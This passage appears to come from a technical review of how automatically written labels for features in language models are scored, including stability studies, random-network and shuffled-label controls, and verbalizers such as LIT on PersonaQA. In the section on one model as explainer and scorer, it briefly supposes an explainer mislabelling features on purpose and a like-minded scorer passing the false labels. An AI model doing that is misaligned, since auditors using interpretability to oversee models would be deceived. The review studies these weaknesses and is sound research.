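Clarity is high when a label is specific enough to produce texts that activate the feature. One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", meaning already achieved, but its label was "belt". Texts about belts don't activate it, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. The label "concern for others" would probably have the same profile if the model wrote mostly about kindness. If the model happened to write about equal access to hospitals, clarity would be high and the error would go unnoticed.

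Because the formula takes an absolute value, a feature also scores well if it is reliably less active on texts that fit the label. Puri and colleagues used the absolute value because some neurons represent a concept by becoming less active. We therefore can't tell from a high clarity score for "fairness" whether fairness raises or lowers the feature's activity.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts from different parts of the feature's activation range. The scorer rates the concept in each text as 0 (absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly expressed), and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. The score measures how well the feature's activity separates the remaining two groups. A low score means that many texts expressing the concept barely activate the feature, or that other texts activate it just as much.

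Purity uses the same ratings to test whether strong activations occur only on the concept. The researchers sort the texts by activation and go down the list:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ texts that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts found by that point. If there are four texts and the first and third express the concept, purity is $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.83$. Purity is good at exposing a label that mentions only one subject when the feature fires on two unrelated ones. It wouldn't expose the error in "concern for others", because every text that strongly activates the feature expresses concern for others. A label vague enough to fit every text in the sample would get a perfect score.

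In detection, the scorer predicts the target's activations, which count as the correct answers. Responsiveness and purity instead treat the scorer's ratings as the correct answers and test whether the feature follows them. If the scorer rates fairness incorrectly, a feature that tracks fairness well will get a low purity score.

Discarding the texts rated 1 makes the ratings more reliable but removes the cases that matter most for a value. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's ratings matched GPT-4o's on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1. A text about a bonus that some people consider fair could easily be rated 1, and such texts are the best evidence of where a feature's boundary lies.

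Puri and colleagues also examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier team had trained the explainer that wrote these labels to get high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse than average on purity.

Language models also write the texts used to score clarity and do all the rating. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce bias. They give the example of a model that labels features for a concept in a particular language, but names the language only when it isn't English. Similarly, a model might label one feature "fairness" and another "fairness in Confucian ethics" even though each is equally tied to a particular tradition.

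### Scores from changing the feature

FADE's fourth measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing the feature changes what the target writes. The researchers multiply the feature's activity by a range of factors while the target continues random texts, and the scorer rates how often the continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that do so when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

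$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

For example, if 10% of continuations are about fairness with the feature at zero and 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20. Puri and colleagues found a slightly lower average, 0.17, for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, and an average of about 0.01 for neurons in the same model. Most labels that describe a feature's inputs reasonably well therefore predict little about its effect on outputs, at least by this measure. The score doesn't capture suppression of a concept or whether the altered text still makes sense.

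Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring asks how much more likely the label seems after the scorer has read text from the altered model:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the label and $p$ is the probability the scorer gives it. A score of 0.7 means that the altered text makes the label about twice as probable. Very strong changes can make the target model repeat one phrase, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the change shifts the target model's next-token predictions.

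In Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature made the model write words associated with reputation, although its input-based label had a detection score of only 0.6. A team that kept only labels with high detection scores would have discarded this feature.

These two methods are the only ones here that test what a feature does, so they come closest to testing a disposition. But, like output-based labels, they mostly capture changes in what the target writes about. If raising a feature makes the target split bonuses equally without comment, the score for the label "fairness" depends on the scorer's standard of fairness. A scorer that favors equal shares will assign the label a higher probability, but one that favors reward for merit may not.

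### How stable the scores are

Before a score can be accurate, it has to be stable, so that the same feature gets about the same score when the researchers change something irrelevant. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, tests this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, using SAE features from two target models: Pythia-160M, which is very small, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The researchers aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and changed one thing at a time:

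- the corpus (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the sample of activating texts (five random draws of 10 from the feature's top 100)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

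An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps the same score whatever changes, and the researchers count anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the Pythia result first, then the Apertus result.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
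| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to the simulation or detection scores, which suggests that they depend on the label's meaning. Changing the texts changed all four scores a lot. For one Pythia feature, all five samples led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variables, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

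Some instability across corpora is legitimate, since a feature may really behave differently on computer code. The labels can also change. One Apertus feature got a label about headings and titles from one collection of web text, about physical properties from a second, about who said or believed something from Wikipedia, and about assembly language from code. These labels have almost nothing in common, yet their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. A label's score therefore applies only to the kind of text used in the test. If a team uses legal documents to label a feature "fairness", the label could score well on more legal documents even if chat transcripts would produce a quite different label.

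The results for different samples are harder to interpret. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.52 for one draw and −0.12 for another. If each feature had its own independent sample, averages over more than 200 features should differ by only a few hundredths. The averages for the five draws also rise and fall in the same order on Apertus as on Pythia. Something that all the features shared within a draw probably caused this, such as taking texts from the same positions in every feature's list of 100. Purity has the same pattern, so with independent samples both scores might be more stable than their near-zero ICCs suggest.

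The simulation scores also differ from those in earlier work. The paper defines simulation token by token, but with the prompt in its appendix, the scorer gives one number per text, so the results may not apply to the original method.

Detection looks unstable partly because its scores vary little between features. With 10 activating and 10 random passages, a score can change only in steps of 0.05, which is about the standard deviation across features in the explainer and sampling experiments. One changed answer can therefore move a feature far up or down a ranking, and the ICC will be low even if each score barely changes.

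The two explainers got very similar average scores:

| Explainer | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash, on Pythia | 0.740 | 0.643 | 0.555 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o mini, on Pythia | 0.753 | 0.637 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Gemini Flash, on Apertus | 0.672 | 0.617 | 0.520 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o mini, on Apertus | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.525 | 0.589 |

The two explainers disagreed more about which features were easiest to explain. On Pythia, their lists of the ten features with the highest detection scores had only one feature in common, although ties probably account for much of this. A researcher who picks the best-scoring value features for closer study could easily end up with different ones after switching explainers.

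For every score and both target models, choices of this kind accounted for more of the variance than the design of the SAE did. Higher scores are therefore not a good reason to conclude that one team's value labels are better than another's, unless both teams used the same texts and procedure.

### One model as explainer and scorer

Gemini Flash did all the scoring in the study and wrote all the labels except GPT-4o mini's in the explainer comparison. Without at least a second scorer, we can't measure how much a score rises when one model both writes and tests a label. Gemini Flash didn't give its own labels higher scores overall, which is mildly reassuring. But GPT-4o mini's labels tended to be longer and may have been better, so a bias in Gemini Flash toward its own labels could have hidden part of the difference.

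Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which raises the same issue. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while detection and fuzzing became slightly more stable. The uncertainty is too large to conclude much from this.

The same model often both writes a description and judges it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark applied to more than 200 SAEs, uses one model to write each description and then predict activations from it.

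Recent work gives some reason for concern about using language models as judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measures how far each of 20 models favours its own answers. Eight favoured their own, nine were biased against their own, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers (0.307) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the strongest bias against its own (−0.229). *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred candidates and technologies aligned with themselves, and that telling them to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. Those models chose between options rather than judging answers, so the result is weaker evidence about scorers.

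Neither result is about feature labels, and nobody seems to have shown directly that models prefer their own labels. Both results also concern how models treat their own output, so they leave open whether models favour the output of similar models. The closest evidence on labels comes from Paulo and colleagues, who had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the same set of labels. The two models' detection and fuzzing scores had similar distributions, and Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. If Llama wrote those labels, as in the paper's standard procedure, it scored them no higher than Claude did.

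Self-preference might have little effect on detection, because the scorer uses the label only to make predictions, which researchers check against the target's activations. It could more obviously affect the results when researchers ask a model to judge the labels themselves, either by picking the better of two or by saying how well one fits.

The circularity would remain even if the scorer had no self-preference or didn't know who wrote the label, because a model that is biased against its own writing will still understand "concern for others" as it did when it wrote the label. Zhang and Wang paired each of two explainers with each of two judges on six SAEs, but they did this to check their result about dominant features, not to look for shared errors.

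An explainer could also mislabel features on purpose, and a scorer with the same aims could pass the false labels.

### How far the scores agree with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). They averaged the ratings for each feature over at least five texts and compared the averages with the automatic scores. The comparison included two methods that need less compute. Surprisal tests whether the label makes activating texts easier for a language model to predict, and embedding tests whether the label and the texts are close in meaning according to a small text-embedding model.

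| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |

With 81 labels, the true correlation for fuzzing could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.8, so the order of the top three is uncertain. People also agreed best with fuzzing, although it was the least stable score overall in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The two studies used different scorers and different numbers of test texts, and fuzzing may need more texts than the later study used.

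These correlations are respectable for ordinary features, but the rating scale has no option for a label that is too broad. Someone who reads a demand for equal access to hospitals next to the label "concern for others" could reasonably rate the label 3 or 4. The human ratings would then be consistent with the 0.90 from the test with random texts, and neither would show the error that appears with the texts about kindness.

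Human labels don't provide a clear standard either. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's. In EleutherAI's earlier version of the comparison, one of the researchers wrote the human labels for 35 features. EleutherAI adds that people don't always write labels to score well on detection and fuzzing, and that the labels people find good may need to be scored differently.

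Puri and colleagues found that larger models make better raters, but their test involved no people. They treated GPT-4o's ratings as correct and measured how often smaller models agreed with them. This is a sensible way to choose a cheaper substitute for GPT-4o, but if GPT-4o misunderstands a value, models that misunderstand it in the same way will score best.

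## Testing the scores against random models and shuffled labels

A high score means little unless the same procedure gives low scores when there is nothing to find. Researchers can check this with a null model, a comparison case in which nothing has been learned, such as a network with random weights. If the explainer's labels for a random network score as well as its labels for a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that the target model learned anything.

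If, for example, 80% of the trained network's labels and 75% of the random network's labels score highly, a high score multiplies the odds that a label came from the trained network by only 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07.

### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

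- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token
- the model's own starting weights, from before any training
- a control, in which they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looked different every time

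They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, using every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the features' labels and also scored them, mainly by fuzzing.

In many settings, the trained and random networks got similar scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. The paper plots its main results as curves, but it also lists 16 randomly chosen features for each version of the largest model, and the table gives the averages over those features. Token entropy measures how many different tokens a feature fires on.

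| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Starting weights | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With only 16 features per row, the differences between the first four scores could easily be due to chance. The control shows that Llama doesn't give high scores to just any label. A high score requires some consistent relation between the text and the feature's activity, but a random network can provide one.

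The result also held for SAEs trained on ten times as much text and for SAEs of different sizes. The effect of the target model's size is less clear. Heap and colleagues say that random networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters and that the gap between random and trained networks narrowed in larger models. But they also describe the curves for the 70-million-parameter model as similar, so the gap there was probably modest. They cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which the scores did separate trained from random networks. Another study used models trained on chess games and found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from them than from random models.

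### What a random network preserves

A random network can have features that are easy to label because the text it processes already has structure. Each word is rare and has the same embedding wherever it occurs. In one of the random networks, a feature fires on the word "vegetables". Llama's label for it was correct and scored 0.96, even though the network had learned nothing about vegetables.

Heap and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Suppose an input $\mathbf{x}$ combines a few active items from a long list $\mathbf{z}$, each with its own direction in the matrix $D$, plus some noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

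$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}) = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The output still combines the same few items, but along new directions, so an SAE can find them there too. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small simulations, random networks with such steps preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. The researchers leave open whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in full-sized models.

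Token entropy does separate the trained network from the random ones. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token $t$, across the texts that activate it most, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The "vegetables" feature has an entropy of 0 because it fires on only one token. In the random networks, entropy stays low at every layer. In the trained network it rises with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The noise control has high entropy and poor scores because its features fire on many unrelated tokens. Only the trained network has features that fire on many different tokens and still get good labels.

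The random network can even score higher than the trained one. Among the printed features from the three deepest layers, the trained network's average 0.75 and the fully random network's average 0.87. Each average covers only six features, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a feature that fires on one word is easier to describe than one that fires on an idea. Someone who kept only the best-scoring labels could end up with features that detect individual words rather than ideas.

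Comparing scores against random models matters a lot for value labels, because an untrained network could easily have a feature that fires on the word "unfair", and the label "fairness" would score well on it. The evidence that a feature represents the concept of fairness is much stronger if it also fires on "rigged", "favouritism" and "but it was my turn".

### Random directions in a trained model

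Another kind of null test keeps the trained model and makes the SAE partly random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how strongly each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one of these at random values and trained the other. In a milder version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

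GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE for Gemma 2 2B, then used each label to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. For one common SAE design, the predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 with full training and 0.88 in the milder version. The paper concludes that scores like these aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The 0.88 is less damaging than it looks, because the limit still leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that the SAE has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also trained, and it determines which texts activate a feature, which is all this kind of label describes. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about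 30% of features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for features with random firing patterns, but far fewer than in the trained SAE.

The results for changing features are more worrying, because researchers often treat such experiments as stronger evidence than labels. One test replaces the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", after which the model should say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The fully trained SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher activity levels, the version with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the milder version reached 0.78. The test involves learning which features to swap, so a large enough set of arbitrary directions will include some useful ones. Someone who changes a "fairness" feature and sees fairer decisions should therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of equal strength.

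Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of these directions and the fourth found 43%, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The directions they found were mostly the most common ones. If real SAEs behave similarly, a value that rarely comes up in the training text may have no feature to label.

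An earlier paper, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, reached a more favourable result when it compared learned features with random directions and individual neurons. Learned features have a built-in threshold that filters out weak activity, so the researchers also tested them without it. The learned features still scored clearly better.

Comparisons with random directions depend on how researchers choose those directions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a uniformly random direction can be too weak a baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Daniel, 2024) found that an earlier random baseline was flawed because it subtracted the original activation. With a better-matched baseline, the errors that sparse autoencoders make no longer seemed to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

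*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, is part of a recent return to studying neurons. It argues that the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are meaningful units in their own right, and its analysis of what neurons compute includes random-direction baselines. In a separate test, a judge model that reads a neuron's description can predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron will fire. The passages that don't activate the neuron are random text, so this test has the same weakness as detection with random passages.

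### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also keep the same model and features but give each feature another feature's label. If the scores stay high, the labels are not specific to their features. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports this check for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and another in which the explainer labels groups of randomly chosen texts. PRISM writes five labels per neuron, and guessing scores 0.5.

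| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Labels written from random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Labels from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM's labels pass both checks. The two averages fall nearly to chance, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap with those for the real labels. PRISM's other measure, the difference in average activation, also falls, but it varies so much between neurons that most of the drops are not significant.

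The best-of-five column shows how much selection alone can raise a score. The best of five labels taken from other neurons averages 0.65, because one of five wrong labels will often fit by luck. The 0.85 for real labels should therefore be compared with about 0.65, not with 0.5. The best of five wrong labels also does about as well as OpenAI's single label for the right neuron, which scored 0.64.

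Ordinary shuffling is too easy a test for value labels. If a feature for equal treatment is mislabeled "concern for others", that label will still score much higher than a label about commas. A better check would shuffle labels only among features with value labels, so that "fairness" is swapped with "kindness" or "loyalty". If the scores barely fell, the labels would distinguish moral texts from other texts but not one value from another.

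### New texts that resemble the old ones

A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature fires on harmful requests in general, but you can't tell from the activating texts which harmful requests it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses without using labels. They had GPT-4.1 mini read 15 short texts that activate a feature and write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

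They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the usual label score. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. An auditor who relied on one of those 23 features to detect harmful requests would miss most of the requests.

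To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating texts. The failures are therefore mostly due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. A "fairness" feature could fail to activate on text about unfair pay if another feature covers pay disputes. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, so adding features may make this worse.

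The share of insensitive features could be higher among value features. Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the features they sampled because the features were too rare or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the texts. They acknowledge that this may favour simple features. A feature that fires on an injustice only when the text includes a whole paragraph of context would probably have been excluded.

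Leaving out the label removes one source of circularity. In early trials, adding an automatic label to GPT-4.1 mini's instructions made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general. GPT-4.1 mini still has to work out what the examples have in common. If it mistakes equal treatment for kindness, its texts won't activate the feature, and the score will fall even if the feature is good. This is a safer error than giving a bad label a high score.

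High sensitivity isn't evidence of learning, though. A feature in a random network that fires only on "vegetables" would probably have very high sensitivity, since any imitation of its examples would contain the word.

The new texts also share the limits of the old ones. If all 15 examples are court reports, GPT-4.1 mini will write more court reports. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem as an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model whose neurons could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the finding among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. The Apertus feature that got four unrelated labels from four collections of text shows that SAE features have the same problem.

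### Counting moral labels in a random network

The random-network test would be simple to adapt to values. Researchers would train SAEs on the target model and on a random copy of it, label both sets of features with the same explainer and texts, and count how many labels in each set mention moral matters. Heap and colleagues did not make this count, and none of the other studies above ran the test.

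Heap and colleagues print 57 labels for features of the random networks. Four concern authority, official rules or gratitude, and none concerns fairness, honesty or deception. Of the 19 labels they print for the trained network, three concern harm, violence or intimidation. These samples are much too small to compare, but the four labels from random networks show that moral labels can arise without any learning.

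One of the four is right. It refers to guidelines and regulations, and the feature fires on the word "rules". The other three attach a social meaning to a string of letters:

- A feature that fires on "Pres", as in "Presumably", "Preserve" and "Prescription", has a label that mentions positions of authority. It scored 0.92.
- A feature that fires on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the city of Starkville, has a label about people or entities with authority over something.
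- A feature labelled as polite expressions of gratitude scored 0.95, but its printed examples fire on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "Découvrir".

The printed examples don't explain why the gratitude label scored so well. Other texts that activate the feature may fit the label better, or the scorer may have succeeded for some reason unrelated to gratitude.

The 19 labels for the noise control are more reassuring, because none of them mentions anything moral. Llama described those features in vague grammatical terms, such as function words and punctuation. It apparently doesn't give moral labels to texts that have nothing in common, although with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

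A full study should include the noise control, because moral labels there could come only from the explainer and the texts it read. If the random network had more moral labels than the noise control, the extra labels would reflect moral words in the text, or strings of letters that the explainer associates with those words. Moral labels would be evidence of learning only if the trained network had more of them than the random network. Researchers should also compare features with similar token entropy, because a trained network could have fewer features for single moral words and more for moral ideas, leaving the total unchanged.

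To count the labels about morality, people could sort them without knowing which network each came from. A search for moral words would miscount, because one label from a random network is about past-tense verbs but gives "honor" as an example.

The study would need far more than 100 features per SAE. If 3% of labels were moral in the trained network and 2% in the random one, researchers would need about 3,800 labels from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Writing that many labels would cost less than $2 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated. Heap and colleagues needed about ten hours on a single GPU for each version of a model with a billion parameters.

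Finding more moral labels in the trained network than in a random one wouldn't show that the individual labels are right, because mistaken moral labels on learned features would also increase the difference.

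## When the explainer answers from its own knowledge

A verbalizer reads the target's activations directly, but it is still a language model with its own knowledge of the world and expectations about how people and chatbots behave. It can use these to produce a fluent answer even when the activations don't contain the answer.

### How verbalizers read an activation

The earliest methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, both date from 2024 and need no training. Researchers run the target on a text, copy the last token's activation at one layer, and insert it in place of x in a second prompt such as "The country of origin for x". The verbalizer, often a copy of the target, then continues the sentence. This can work because a copy of the target already processes activations of the same form.

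Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer instead. Its training data, called LatentQA, contains conversations in which an assistant is told how to behave, for example to act like a pirate. Each conversation comes with questions and answers about the assistant, such as that its tone is formal and professional. The verbalizer receives the target's activations for every token at one layer and learns to give these answers. Activation oracles are trained in the same way, but also learn to answer yes-or-no classification questions and predict nearby words.

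*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that a verbalizer trained on too little or too uniform data may memorise superficial links between activations and explanations. LatentQA has a further problem for anyone studying values, because its correct answers come from the assistant's instructions, not from a measurement of what the target does. If the instructions call for fairness and the target ignores them, "fair" is still the correct answer. A language model, OpenAI's o1, also generated the dataset. *Building Better Activation Oracles* adds that the activations may often lack the details needed to answer the questions, in which case training rewards guessing.

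### The same questions without the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which is in the target's activations but can't be obtained from its input text alone. They began with a test that earlier studies had used to show that verbalizers work. The target reads a phrase such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbalizer has to name the country's official currency from the activations. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport, a product's maker or a star's constellation. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the phrase and the question as text, with no activations.

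| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT must have used the activations, because they were its only source of information about the coin. But the test can't show whether LIT read "New Zealand" from them and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge, or read "dollar" because the target had already worked it out. The Patchscopes results were also unstable. When the researchers ran the same Llama experiment one step after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

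Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from activations. Given the activations of every token, this model rebuilt the text nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap. An ordinary copy of Llama that answered from this rebuilt text averaged 0.64, the same as LIT.

Text rebuilt from a single activation kept the general shape of the original but lost details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers from the rebuilt text averaged about 0.31, compared with about 0.10 for Patchscopes when limited to one attempt from the same layer.

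*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the rebuilding step explicit. The method first writes out the text it recovers from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions from that text. An auditor can read the recovered text to see what an answer about fairness is based on. But the method is unlikely to reveal a value that never appeared in the original passage, because its training rewards recovering that passage.

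### PersonaQA

To test whether a verbalizer can report what the target has learned, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had learned. They invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained the target on 500 short biographies and interviews about each person. This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the facts follow stereotypes, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the facts are shuffled among the people, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names, countries and foods are made up.

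The target then read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to complete a sentence giving his country of origin. The table gives Llama's accuracy on country of origin.

| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped facts | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantastical facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of LIT's 0.72 score in the first version probably came from its own knowledge rather than from reading the target model. In the second version, the target had learned shuffled countries, but Li and colleagues found that 94% of LIT's answers still matched the original stereotyped ones. Without this second version, the 0.72 would have looked like good evidence that LIT can read a model's knowledge.

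Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge. That is the most likely explanation, but the target was also a Llama model and had surely associated the name Aziz with Pakistan before anyone trained it on biographies. Its activations may still have contained that association, and LIT may have correctly decoded it even though it was out of date. Either way, an auditor would get the wrong answer about what the target had since learned. The same problem could occur with a model that developers have retrained to have new values.

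The zeros for the fantastical facts are less damaging than they look, because a verbalizer can't read facts that aren't in the activations. The target had learned these facts. When the researchers gave it the start of a sentence about a person, it completed the sentence correctly 50–92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But "My name is" followed by a name doesn't require the target to retrieve a favourite food, so the activations may not have contained one. In a later experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the activations was right only about 25% of the time. LIT's more serious failing is that it named a country even though the activations may not have contained one.

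### Chance in a list of ten answers

Li and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the verbalizer has learned facts that the target hasn't. They trained a verbalizer on an enlarged fantastical dataset and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on it. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 0.27 over the six attributes and Patchscopes averaged 0.37. The researchers interpreted these scores as the verbalizer reporting its own knowledge.

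Chance could explain much of this. Each attribute had ten or fewer possible answers, so a verbalizer that had learned the list and picked at random would be right at least 10% of the time, and more often if it favoured a common answer. Patchscopes also gets many attempts. The researchers insert each activation at all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn and count the question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. With $m$ independent guesses from ten equally common answers, the chance of at least one success is

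$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{9}{10}\right)^m$$

This gives 0.34 for four guesses, 0.41 for five and 0.97 for 32. The outputs from different layers are far from independent, but Patchscopes would reach 0.37 if they were equivalent to between four and five independent guesses. Li and colleagues don't report a chance level for this experiment.

Two comparisons support the guessing explanation. When the researchers asked the verbalizer's underlying model directly, before its LIT training, it completed 97% of the sentences about favourite sports correctly. As a verbalizer, it scored 0.26 on sports. If it had recognised the names and recalled the facts, it should have done much better. The scores were also about the same when the target did know the facts and the people were new to the verbalizer:

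| Who had learned about these people | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| The verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

According to the paper, the first row suggests that a verbalizer succeeds once it has trained on the same kind of data as the target. But if the verbalizer does equally well with a target that lacks the relevant information, the first row is weak evidence that it read anything from the target.

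The experiment still shows that any answer naming an invented sport such as Zephyrball must come from the verbalizer, because an ordinary Llama model has never encountered one. The answers were confabulations, whether the verbalizer recalled or guessed them. Researchers could separate recall from guessing by asking the same questions with activations from a different person's name, or with random noise.

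Li and colleagues ran a similar check on the shuffled facts, where Patchscopes had seemed to do fairly well on sports (0.24) and board games (0.27). They asked Llama each question 32 times without activations and again counted a question as correct if any of the answers was right. Llama scored 0.19 on both topics, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success was probably luck.

### Activation oracles on a similar test

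Karvonen and colleagues replied to these results. The original dataset was not public, so they made a new version of the shuffled test with 100 invented people. They trained the target on the shuffled facts but trained the oracle only on activations from the original model.

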